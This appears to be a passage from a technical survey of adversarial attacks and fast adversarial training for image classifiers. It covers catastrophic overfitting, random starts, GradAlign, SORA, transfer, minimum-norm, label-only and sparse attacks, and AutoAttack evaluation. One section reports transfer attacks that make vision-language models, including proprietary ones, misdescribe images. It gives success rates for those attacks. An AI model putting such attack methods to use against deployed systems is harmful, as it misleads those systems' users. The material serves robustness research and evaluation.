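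Andriushchenko and Flammarion also reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One filter became an edge detector, which computes differences between neighbouring pixels and so amplifies noise. Its output on clean images was mostly negative, and the network's activation function replaces negative values with zero, so the filter contributed little to the gradient there. Adding a little random noise made nearly half of its outputs positive, and the filter then had a large effect on the gradient. The gradient at a clean image was therefore almost useless for predicting how the network would respond to nearby images. When they set this filter to zero, the average cosine similarity between gradients at clean and randomly perturbed images rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse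 in deep networks.

A model trained on single-step attacks can be accurate on clean images yet have no robustness to iterative attacks. Wong's team trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM that reached 85.2% accuracy on clean images but 0% under PGD. They suggest periodically running a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stopping training when accuracy under the attack drops. Stopping this way preserved a robust accuracy of 38.9%, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training ended early.

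### Six networks with different starts and labels

The six CIFAR-10 networks from Wang and Zhang, described earlier, were trained with a budget of 8 levels. They show whether a different starting point or label in training can prevent the problem. The last column of the table gives accuracy on FGSM images made to attack a different, undefended network.

| Label in training | Random start in training | Clean images | FGSM | 7 steps, clean start | 7 steps, random start | FGSM from another network |
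|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| True label | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% | 48.0% | 88.0% |
| Least likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| Least likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 88.2% |
| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% | 40.3% | 84.3% |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% | 48.4% | 87.1% |

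Training on plain FGSM included no clean images, which may be why the network came to depend on the perturbation. FGSM images made for another network didn't help it, so it seems to have learned a pattern specific to its own gradients.

Adding a random start to training raised accuracy under the seven-step attack from zero to 46.4% with the true label and to 34.1% with the least likely class. Using the most confusing class also prevented a complete collapse, giving 37.6% without a random start. Wang and Zhang attribute the poor results for the least likely class to that attack being weak.

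With a random start, the choice between the true label and the most confusing class made little difference to robustness against iterative attacks. The network trained on the most confusing class was only 0.4 points more accurate under a seven-step attack and 0.5 points under a twenty-step attack. Its advantage under FGSM was 6.8 points, so testing with FGSM alone would have greatly exaggerated the benefit.

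These remedies work only for a limited range of perturbation budgets. Wang and Zhang report severe label leaking and gradient masking when they trained with single-step attacks at larger budgets, such as 12 or 16 levels on CIFAR-10. The same happened on ImageNet at 16 levels, so they used two-step attacks there.

### Does a random start help by adding variety?

Wong and colleagues compared starting points and step sizes for FGSM training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. They tested each network using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

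| Starting point in training | Step size | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Each network took about 12 minutes to train, compared with 69 minutes for training on 7-step PGD, which gave 50.7% robust accuracy. The perturbations from the previous batch belonged to different images, so they contained no useful information about the new ones. Wong's team concluded that the starting point mainly needs to differ from the clean image.

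They suggested that random starts work by varying how far pixel values move. FGSM from the clean image moves every pixel value by exactly ε, apart from clipping, so the network never learns to resist smaller changes. A step of 16/255 from a random start also takes every value to the edge of the region, which would explain why that network collapsed. To support this explanation, they found that PGD perturbations contained more intermediate values for collapsed networks than for robust ones.

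Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on 10-step PGD perturbations with every value moved to the edge of its allowed range. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so a network can become robust without seeing intermediate values. This doesn't prove that variety is useless for single-step training, because iterative attacks are better than single-step attacks at choosing which edge each value should move to.

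Their next experiment is more direct. As explained earlier, a random start followed by projection shortens the average perturbation. With a step of 10/255, its typical ℓ2 length is the same as that of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. They trained networks with both attacks, and with ordinary FGSM, stopping before any collapse:

- FGSM with a step of 8/255 gave 36.4% robust accuracy.
- FGSM with a step of 7/255 gave 45.4%.
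- A random start with a step of 10/255 gave 45.6%.

At this budget, a slightly shorter step worked as well as a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that random starts help because they shorten the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. The disadvantage of a shorter step is that training never produces examples at the full budget.

A random start is also unnecessary when training uses two steps. At ε = 8/255, two steps of ε/2 gave 48.4% robust accuracy from the clean image and 45.1% from a random point. Doubling the step size to ε raised the accuracy with a random start to 48.1%. This matches the earlier calculation of reach, since two steps of ε/2 cannot cross the whole region.

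### Keeping gradients aligned

If training fails because the gradient changes too quickly, another remedy is to penalise the change directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a multiple of

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y) )

to the training loss, where η is a random point in the allowed region. Minimising this penalty requires differentiating through the gradients themselves, which makes training about three times slower than FGSM training.

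The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, with the same budget in training and testing. "Free" adversarial training processes each batch eight times and uses every backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| "Free" training | 45.9% | 0.0% |
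| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

Training with plain FGSM worked up to about 6/255. A random start extended this to 9/255, but accuracy was zero at 10/255. Two-step PGD had a standard deviation of 14 points at 16/255, so some runs collapsed and others did not. GradAlign did not collapse even at 32/255, but at 16/255 it was 4.4 points behind 10-step PGD, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 20.6%.

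The limits also depend on the dataset. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, training with a random start had already failed at 8/255, while GradAlign reached 42.1% robust accuracy and 10-step PGD reached 52.1%. On ImageNet at 6/255, the random start appeared to cause the failure. Robust accuracy was 0.1% with it and 20.6% with plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs, so the difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a random start is harmless.

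### Smoothing and larger noise

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, offered another explanation for random starts. Instead of the loss at one point, consider its average over random noise:

L̄(δ) = average over η of L(x + δ + η, y).

Averaging smooths out narrow bumps, and gradient methods can take longer steps on a smoother function. The gradient at one random start is a noisy estimate of the gradient of this average. In the earlier example, the slope was −1 within 0.1 of the clean input and +1 elsewhere. The gradient at the clean input has the wrong sign, but the average slope from −1 to 1 is +0.8.

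Chen and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was smaller at randomly perturbed images than at clean ones. They regard the shorter-step explanation as a special case of their own, since high curvature in the loss can also make a step too long. The results for FGSM with a step of 7/255 fit both explanations.

They also found random starts unreliable. In ten training runs at about 8/255, the best network had 46.3% robust accuracy, but the average was 42.1% because some runs failed.

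Their own method, backward smoothing, chooses a start that changes the network's output:

1. Add a small random number to each logit for the clean image to create a target output.
2. Take one gradient step from the clean image to bring the network's output closer to this target.
3. Take one more step, to make the output as different as possible from the clean output.

This method uses starts similar to output-diversified ones, but for training. The table compares it with other methods on CIFAR-10, including TRADES, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs.

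| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Single step with random start | 46.3% | 82 minutes |
| TRADES, 1 step | 47.0% | 126 minutes |
| TRADES, 2 steps | 48.8% | 164 minutes |
| Backward smoothing | 52.5% | 164 minutes |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 52.7% | 482 minutes |

The fairest comparison is with two-step TRADES, which takes the same time and uses the same kind of loss. Backward smoothing was 3.7 points better, so the choice of start seems to matter even after accounting for the extra gradient. However, Chen's team tested only one budget, about 8/255, so their results don't show whether the method would work at 10/255 and above, where ordinary random starts fail.

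*Make Some Noise* (2022) goes further by treating the noise as data augmentation rather than part of the attack. Its method, N-FGSM, draws noise from a range of −k to k that can be larger than the budget, then adds a gradient step without clipping the total back to ε. If the noise and the step direction are unrelated, the mean squared change to each pixel value is

k²/3 + α².

With k = 2ε and α = ε, for example, N-FGSM's perturbation is typically 1.53 times as long as FGSM's. If random starts worked only by shortening perturbations, these longer perturbations should make collapse more likely. But You and Lee list N-FGSM among the methods that prevent catastrophic overfitting. This suggests that the noise itself helps, as the smoothing explanation predicts.

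Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar method in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned logits instead of gradients, which halved the training time and improved performance. They then found they could drop the alignment too and keep only the noise, which they add to the image rather than to the perturbation.

This may work because a network that relies on the noise-sensitive filter Andriushchenko and Flammarion found will make more mistakes on noisy training images, so training would tend to weaken that filter. Noise is not enough without a gradient step, though. An ImageNet network that Kurakin's team trained on random perturbations alone was no more accurate under FGSM than an undefended network.

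### Reusing earlier perturbations

An attack can also start from a perturbation that an earlier attack found for the same image. "Free" training does this while it repeats a batch, but it still collapsed at 16/255. Two later methods described by You and Lee, FGSM-PGI and FGSM-PGK, store each image's perturbation and use it as the starting point in the next epoch. If the network has changed little since then, the new step continues the earlier attack, so training gets some of the benefit of an iterative attack while computing only one new step.

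Storing a perturbation for every training image takes a lot of memory on large datasets. At one byte per value, the perturbations take about 154 megabytes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and about 193 gigabytes for ImageNet's 1.28 million images at the usual resolution. FGSM-UAP, a 2024 method, avoids this by keeping a small set of perturbations that work on many images.

### Changing the loss or the step size

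You and Lee change the training loss and keep the attack the same. They replace the cross-entropy on the attacked image with the quadratic upper bound described earlier, which penalises large changes to the logits in any direction.

This discourages a network from curving its loss surface to defeat FGSM, as a two-class example shows. Suppose the clean logits are 2 for the correct class and 0 for the other.

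| Logits after the attack | Cross-entropy | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), attack succeeds | 2.13 | 2.60 |
| (4, −2), attack makes the network more confident | 0.002 | 1.65 |

Under ordinary training, the second outcome has almost the lowest possible loss. The quadratic bound still penalizes it because the logits have changed a lot, so training no longer rewards the network for making FGSM images easier to classify than clean ones. But the bound uses only the point that the attack finds, so the loss could still be high between that point and the clean image.

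The bound can also be too pessimistic late in training, when the network is already fairly robust. You and Lee therefore offer a second version that starts with the bound and gradually shifts to the ordinary loss. After a quarter of the epochs, the bound has a weight of 75%. They report that adding the bound to existing fast training methods significantly improves robustness.

SORA, the 2026 method from Teymourian and colleagues, changes the step size during training. They argue that a large, fixed step encourages what they call epsilon overfitting, in which the network resists perturbations of the size used in training but not smaller ones. Their main example is the collapsed network described earlier, which FGSM fooled at 2/255 but not at 6/255.

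SORA starts each attack at a random point and draws a separate step size, between zero and a limit, for every pixel value. After each batch, it updates this limit with the formula given earlier, α₀/(1 − v). If v falls to −1, which means the slope has reversed, the limit is half of α₀. At the start of training v is 0.99, which would give 100α₀, so a fixed maximum applies instead.

These adjustments need almost no extra computation, because the backward pass that updates the weights can also provide the gradient at the attacked image. Comparing this gradient with the one at the starting point gives an early warning of collapse. In a CIFAR-10 run with ordinary FGSM training, the cosine similarity between the two gradients began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time but takes more computation.

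Teymourian's team report that SORA consistently prevented catastrophic overfitting across datasets and network designs with a single set of hyperparameters. This supports the method as a whole more than the claim that variety is the main reason it works. At a budget of 8/255, plain FGSM matched a random start even though its step size was fixed at 7/255. Kurakin's team drew a new budget between 0 and 16 levels for every attacked training image, but iterative attacks still defeated their network. SORA also adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss, which may matter more than the randomness.

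## Do other kinds of attack depend on their starting point in the same way?

The attacks described so far follow the gradients of the model under attack and keep within a fixed ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. Other attacks work without those gradients, look for the smallest successful change, or change only a few pixels. The starting point affects these attacks in different ways. A random first step makes a perturbation less likely to fool a second model. Extra restarts bring mostly small gains to searches for the smallest change. When the attacker sees only the predicted label, a good starting point can reduce the number of queries by more than two thirds.

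### Perturbations made on one model and tried on another

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model, the source, and applies it to another, the target. This often works without access to the target's weights, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four undefended ImageNet networks with a budget of 16 levels. Two of them were copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training images. The table shows results with one copy as the source and the other as the target. A successful example is an image that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

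| | FGSM | BIM | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source's error rate on all perturbed images | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Successful examples that also fool the target | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Target's error rate on all perturbed images | 52% | 51% | 32% |

The attack that most often fools the source model transfers worst to other models. Kurakin's team suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the source model's weights, but they did not test this.

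The difference between FGSM and BIM is much smaller in the last row than in the middle row. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so FGSM adds errors on roughly 43% of images at the source, BIM on 56% and the least likely class attack on 78%. Multiplying these figures by the transfer rates gives the share of images on which the added errors transfer, which is 24%, 26% and 10%. BIM fools the source more often, but a smaller share of its successes transfer, so the two attacks are nearly equal. FGSM's advantage is therefore largest for an attacker who tests each image on the source and sends only the successful ones. Across all twelve pairs of networks, FGSM's transfer rate was between 47% and 59% and BIM's between 30% and 46%, but the target's overall error rate was only 1 to 10 percentage points higher under FGSM.

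The label made a bigger difference than the number of steps. BIM and the attack that targets the least likely class take the same steps, yet their transfer rates differ by 33 points. A single-step attack aimed at a distant label can still transfer. Tramèr and colleagues targeted the least likely class in a single step at nearly the same budget, and the error rate was 39.2% from Inception v3 to Inception v4 and 43.8% in the other direction. Kurakin's figures for the same two designs were 45% and 47% with FGSM, and 27% and 30% with the iterative attack on the least likely class. The trained networks and test images were different, so small gaps mean little, but aiming at a distant class seems to harm transfer mainly when the attack does it over many steps.

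A larger budget helps adversarial examples transfer to other models even when it hardly helps them fool the source model. When Kurakin's team doubled the budget from 8 to 16 levels, successful examples on the source model increased by less than 1%, while those that transferred increased by more than 20%.

### A random first step and a steadier direction

R+FGSM, which takes a random step before its gradient step, was stronger than the ordinary single-step attack on all five of Tramèr's ImageNet networks when the attacker had the networks' gradients. With transferred images, it was weaker. The table gives error rates for attacks that target the least likely class.

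| Source | Target | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 39.2% | 37.2% |
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, adversarially trained | 35.6% | 30.7% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception v3 | 36.4% | 26.7% |

The random step lowered the target's error rate by 0.5 to 9.7 points for all twenty pairs of different networks, probably because it uses part of the budget on noise. On the source, a better gradient more than makes up for this loss, but the improvement seems specific to the source. In the last row, the error rate with the random step is only 4.7 points above the rate on clean images.

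Transfer can even help against the adversarially trained Inception v3, whose own gradient is misleading. A single step computed on the ordinary Inception v3 fools it 35.6% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a single step computed on the adversarially trained network itself. Tramèr's team used this in their defence, ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained cannot weaken those perturbations by distorting its own gradients. When they tested the resulting networks with single-step, randomised and iterative attacks computed on other models, the FGSM attacks transferred best.

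Momentum offers a compromise between a single gradient, which may fit the source poorly, and many gradients, which may fit it too closely. Dong and colleagues, whose results on undefended networks appeared earlier, replaced the current gradient in BIM with a running total:

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(vₜ₊₁) ).

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm gives every gradient the same total size, and μ sets how much of the old direction remains. Suppose μ is 1 and the first three scaled gradients for two pixel values are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). BIM moves the second value up, down and up again. With momentum, the running totals are (0.6, 0.4), (1.3, 0.1) and (1.8, 0.6), so the second value moves up every time. A brief reversal like this may come from a detail of the source model's loss surface that the target model does not share.

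Dong's team found that adding momentum to iterative attacks made them transfer much better, and better than FGSM, while still fooling the source model on nearly every image. So iterative attacks can take many steps without transferring as poorly as BIM. Momentum also makes the starting point matter for longer, since with μ = 1 the first gradient has as much weight in the last step as the newest gradient.

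### Learned starting points for vision-language models

Recent transfer attacks on vision-language models, which take images as input and produce text, rely on many steps. The attacker tries to make the model describe a source image as if it were a target image. The loss uses the similarity between the two images' internal representations in several openly available image encoders, instead of a class label. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success of these attacks begins to level off only at around 300 steps and can still improve after 1,000.

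In Kurakin's experiments, by contrast, the iterative attacks transferred worse than FGSM. The difference may arise because the newer attacks must work on several encoders at once and often use random crops of the image, which makes it harder to overfit to one source. Shahgir's tests included no single-step gradient attack, so they show that extra steps help these attacks but do not measure the full difference between one step and many.

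These attacks normally begin from random noise. Shahgir and colleagues instead trained a small network on 50,400 pairs of images to produce a starting perturbation for any new pair. This step takes four passes and needs no gradients. An existing attack then continues from the perturbation as usual. The researchers tried three such attacks on six open models, with 300 steps each, and used a language model to judge whether the description of the perturbed image matched that of the target image.

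The learned start raised average success by 7.4, 11.4 and 15.3 percentage points. The gains were similar for object types absent from the training data. On three proprietary frontier models, a stronger version of the best attack improved from 48.8% to 53.2%. The next table shows how the number of steps affected the best attack on the six open models.

| Gradient steps | Random start | Learned start |
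|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 53.4% |
| 50 | | 63.4% |
| 300 | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| 600 | 66.8% | 70.2% |

The advantage falls from 7.4 points to 3.4 when the number of steps doubles, so some of the gain comes from speed. The advantage might disappear with enough steps, but it was still present at 600 steps.

These gains are much larger than the 1 or 2 points that output-diversified starts achieved on adversarially trained classifiers. But the two kinds of start are hardly comparable, because the learned start is already a fairly successful attack and its training used many gradients that are not included in the step counts. The learned start is also specific to the perturbation budget used in training. Perturbations from a generator trained at 16/255 succeeded at most 5.3% of the time when the researchers shrank or clipped them to 8/255. A generator trained at 8/255 improved the best attack at that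 budget from 22.5% to 25.4%.

### Searching for the smallest successful change

A minimum-norm attack has no fixed budget. It solves

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ.

One such search estimates robust accuracy at every budget ε as the share of images for which the smallest change found is larger than ε. PGD needs a separate search for each budget.

DeepFool, an early attack of this kind, treats the classifier as linear around the current point. For each wrong class j it estimates the distance to the boundary as

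(z_y − zⱼ) / ‖∇ₓ(z_y − zⱼ)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

for a change measured in the ℓp norm. This is the same kind of ratio that MALT uses to rank target classes. DeepFool moves to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the classifier errs.

Stopping there can leave the change larger than necessary. In the three-pixel example from the first section, DeepFool with an ℓ∞ norm first changes the values by (+5, −5, +3), where s, the margin of the wrong class, is still −0.31. It then reverses the sign of the first change and reaches the boundary with changes of about (−1.8, −6.6, +3), the largest of which is 6.6 levels. Changes of (−5.1, −5.1, +3), at most 5.1 levels each, are enough, but DeepFool doesn't search for a smaller change once it reaches the boundary.

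The Carlini–Wagner attack includes the size of the change in its objective. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(−m, 0),

where m is the largest margin of any wrong class. The second term is zero once the attack succeeds. If c is too small, the attack prefers a tiny change that fails, and if c is too large, it accepts a bigger change than it needs. The attack therefore searches over values of c, which makes it slower than DeepFool.

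Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, extended DeepFool's approach. Their attack, FAB, repeats these steps:

1. Find the nearest estimated boundary, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the closest point on it to the current image, and the closest point on it to the clean image, allowing only valid pixel values.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, or slightly beyond it. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, the second point had a weight of at most 10%.
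4. If the classifier errs, record the result and move a tenth of the way back towards the clean image.

In the three-pixel example, the boundary estimated at DeepFool's final point is closest to the clean image at about (−4.6, −4.6, +3). This point is near the best solution, so giving it even a small weight moves the search in a useful direction.

FAB's first run starts from the clean image. Each later run starts from a random point half as far from the clean image as the smallest successful change so far. If that smallest change is 6.6 levels, the next run starts 3.3 levels away. PGD draws its starting points from the same region at every restart, whereas FAB's get closer to the clean image as it finds smaller successful changes.

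Croce and Hein tested the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using five budgets for each network and norm. The table gives accuracy averaged over all thirty combinations of network and budget.

| Norm | DeepFool | PGD, 100 starts | FAB, 10 starts | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 58.8% | 46.1% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| ℓ2 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 36.4% | 35.6% |
| ℓ1 | | 49.5% | 33.3% | 29.5% |

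The Carlini–Wagner attack left an average of 45.1% under ℓ2. Going from 10 starts to 100 made FAB stronger on average by less than a point under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but by 3.8 points under ℓ1. FAB's largest gap behind the best attack under ℓ1 fell from 21.8 points with 10 starts to 1.6 points with 100.

PGD's poor results under ℓ1 and ℓ2 are partly due to one MNIST network, which was adversarially trained under ℓ∞ and has gradients that are misleading for PGD. When Croce and Hein left out that network's ℓ1 and ℓ2 results, FAB was still the best attack on most measures. On a simplified version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB under ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

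Restarts also don't make up for an unsuitable loss or step size. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network whose large logits made the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The network kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Dividing the logits by a million lowered this to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB lowered accuracy to 0.3% without these adjustments, because it has no step size and rescaling the logits does not affect it.

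At each step, FAB chooses the nearest wrong class, so its label choice can change during a run. Checking every class takes a lot of computation when there are a thousand, so Croce and Hein also describe a targeted version that fixes one class per run and uses restarts to try others. The targeted version almost always gave lower robust accuracy than the standard version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the standard version was usually better on MNIST. Gowal's MultiTargeted attack showed a similar pattern.

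### When the attacker sees only the predicted label

A decision-based attack sends images to a model and receives only the predicted class. Near the clean image, the predicted class gives almost no information about which direction to move, because small changes don't affect it. Attackers therefore usually start from an image that the model already misclassifies. They search along the line between that image and the clean one until they find the decision boundary, then move along the boundary towards the clean image.

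Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, divide these methods into two groups. Some try random moves along the boundary and keep those that bring the image closer to the original. Others estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary by adding many small random changes uₖ to a boundary point:

n ≈ (1/N) Σ φₖuₖ,

where φₖ is +1 if the change makes the attack succeed and −1 if it does not. At the boundary, both outcomes are common, and the average points towards the adversarial side. At the clean image, every φₖ would be −1 and the average would be noise, which is why this kind of attack cannot simply start there.

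An untargeted attack can start from any misclassified image, including one with heavy noise. A targeted attack must start from an image that the model already assigns to the chosen class. This is usually a real image of that class, and it may be very different from the image under attack.

In *Copy and Paste*, Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019) looked for starting points closer to the original image. They cut out the most distinctive parts of images from the target class and pasted them onto the original. For each original they made 50 candidates, tried the closest ones first, and stopped at the first that the model assigned to the target class. This usually took no more than ten queries. They tested the method on an Inception v3 network with 1,000 ImageNet images and random target classes, and counted an attack as successful once the ℓ2 distance fell below 25.89.

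| Starting point | Success within 500 queries | Within 1,000 | Within 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest image of the target class | 4% | 9% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patches | 29% | 38% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patches, with a retuned search | 32% | 49% | 96% | 1,028 |

Changing the starting point reduced the median number of queries by 72%. The new starting point helps because the patched image is closer to the original and the search can concentrate on the pixels that differ. But some of the patched images were already within the allowed distance, including one with a visible piece of a snake. Diehl and colleagues themselves argue that an image that plainly contains two objects should not count as adversarial, so part of the gain comes from a generous definition of success.

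If the model returns probabilities as well as the label, the attacker can estimate a gradient at the clean image and use it to choose a starting point. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds smooth random patterns to the clean image and estimates a direction from how each one changes the probabilities. It follows that direction until the prediction changes, then begins the boundary search there. According to the paper, this point is often still far from the best one and needs further refinement. An attacker who sees only the label cannot use this method.

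*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a starting point that needs neither probabilities nor queries. The attack uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes each small block of an image as a mixture of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail. It measures how much each pattern varies across the clean image, draws random noise in which each pattern varies by the same amount, converts the noise back to pixels, and keeps only the signs. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to have the same sign, as they often do in a real gradient.

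The distances in the next table are from clean images to the decision boundary of an undefended ResNet-50, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The success rates are for attacks on a vision transformer using at most 500 queries. One search method comes from earlier work, and the other is designed to keep neighbouring pixels together.

| Starting direction | Average ℓ∞ distance | Success, earlier search | Success, new search |
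|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| Uniform noise | 0.315 | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| Image of another class | 0.362 | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Frequency-based noise | 0.078 | 75.5% | 85.5% |

The frequency-based start is about four times closer to the boundary than the alternatives. With the earlier search, it beats both kinds of plain noise but does no better than an image of another class. It clearly outperforms all of them only with the new search. Starting close to the boundary is therefore not enough for an attack to succeed, since the search must also be able to use the pattern in the starting point. The success rates come from about 200 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

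The advantage is largest when few queries are allowed. On the ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05, the complete attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded on 55.0% of images within 50 queries, while the strongest earlier method at that limit succeeded on 22.5%. Within 500 queries the figures were 92.0% and 87.5%, and within 5,000 both attacks succeeded on every image. The attacks differ in their search as well as their starting point, but the narrowing gap resembles the one for learned starts on vision-language models.

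### Changing only a few pixels

Sparse attacks limit how many pixels can change, not how much each one changes. Researchers call this limit an ℓ0 budget. The attack must choose which pixels to change and what values to give them. The set of allowed perturbations is not convex. If the limit is 20 pixels, for example, the average of two allowed perturbations can change 40 and so fall outside the set. This makes it harder to improve a perturbation gradually.

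*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) compared adversarial training with one and with twenty attack steps on CIFAR-10, then tested the networks with a strong combination of sparse attacks that could change 20 pixels.

| Training method | 1 attack step | 20 attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse adversarial training | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| Sparse version of TRADES | 31.0% | 61.7% |

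The gap is more than 30 points for both methods. But in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, single-step training with a random start came within about 5 points of 10-step PGD training. Zhong and colleagues found that random starts did not help prevent catastrophic overfitting in sparse training, although they do help under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1.

The single-step sparse attack fails here because it perturbs the wrong pixels. Zhong's team took the single-step perturbations for one collapsed network and shrank them by different amounts. The network's accuracy was 77.5% on clean images and 90.4% with the full perturbations, and it never fell below 69.1% at any size they tried, but the combined sparse attacks reduced it to zero. Shrinking a sparse perturbation doesn't change which pixels it alters, so remedies that adjust the step size, which can help under ℓ∞, don't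 solve the problem.

Two sparse (ℓ0) perturbations can also be much farther apart than two perturbations under the other norms. Zhong and colleagues give the usual training budgets for CIFAR-10 as 360 changed values under ℓ0, 24 under ℓ1, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞. With these budgets, the greatest possible ℓ2 distance between two allowed perturbations is about 26.8 under ℓ0, 6.9 under ℓ1, 1.0 under ℓ2 and 3.5 under ℓ∞. A single-step sparse attack therefore has far more room to end up somewhere different from an iterative one. The larger distance also makes training less stable, because a slight change in the network's weights can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels. Zhong and colleagues found that the training loss curved more sharply as the weights changed under ℓ0 than under the other norms, even when the ℓ0 attack could change only one pixel.

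The remedy is to smooth the training loss by using soft labels, which spread some of the probability over the wrong classes, and by combining the losses on clean and attacked images. A method that takes soft labels from the network's own earlier predictions and also reweights the training images raised the robust accuracy of plain single-step training from 0.0% to 29.3%. Adding noise to the training images raised it to only 0.3% by itself, but to 43.8% when combined with the soft-label method. The full method reached 63.0% in 50 minutes, compared with 65.5% for the best 20-step method, which took over five hours. The large gap between one step and many in sparse training can therefore be narrowed, but a random start alone does not close it.

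### Comparison of the attack families

The effects below come from different models and use different measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Family | Usual starting point | Effect of changing it | Role of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between classifiers | Clean image | A random first step lowered the target's error rate by 0.5 to 9.7 points | Many steps towards the least likely class transferred worst |
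| Transfer to vision-language models | Random point | A learned start raised success by 7.4 to 15.3 points after 300 steps | A target image replaces the class label |
| Minimum-norm | Clean image, then random points | Using 100 starts instead of 10 lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points under ℓ∞, 0.8 under ℓ2 and 3.8 under ℓ1 | The attack follows the nearest wrong class or tries fixed targets in turn |
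| Decision-based | Misclassified image | Pasted patches reduced median queries by 72%; frequency-based noise raised success by 13 to 23 points over plain noise | The predicted label is the only feedback, and a target class restricts the possible starts |
| Sparse, in single-step training | Random point | A random start did not prevent catastrophic overfitting | Soft labels made training more stable |

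## How should robustness be tested so that these choices do not decide the result?

No single attack works on every network. A reliable test runs several attacks that fail for different reasons and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. The most widely used test of this kind is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Even AutoAttack fails on some networks, so evaluators also need checks that reveal when an attack has failed.

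### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to work without tuning for each new defence. It runs its attacks in order, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

| Attack | Computation per image | Dependence it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps with the true label | Start and step size |
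| Targeted APGD | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | Label, start and scale of the logits |
| Targeted FAB | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | Step size and scale of the logits |
| Square Attack | 5,000 forward passes | Gradient direction |

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. Its first step has length 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed region, so a bad starting point matters less. At certain checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

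- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

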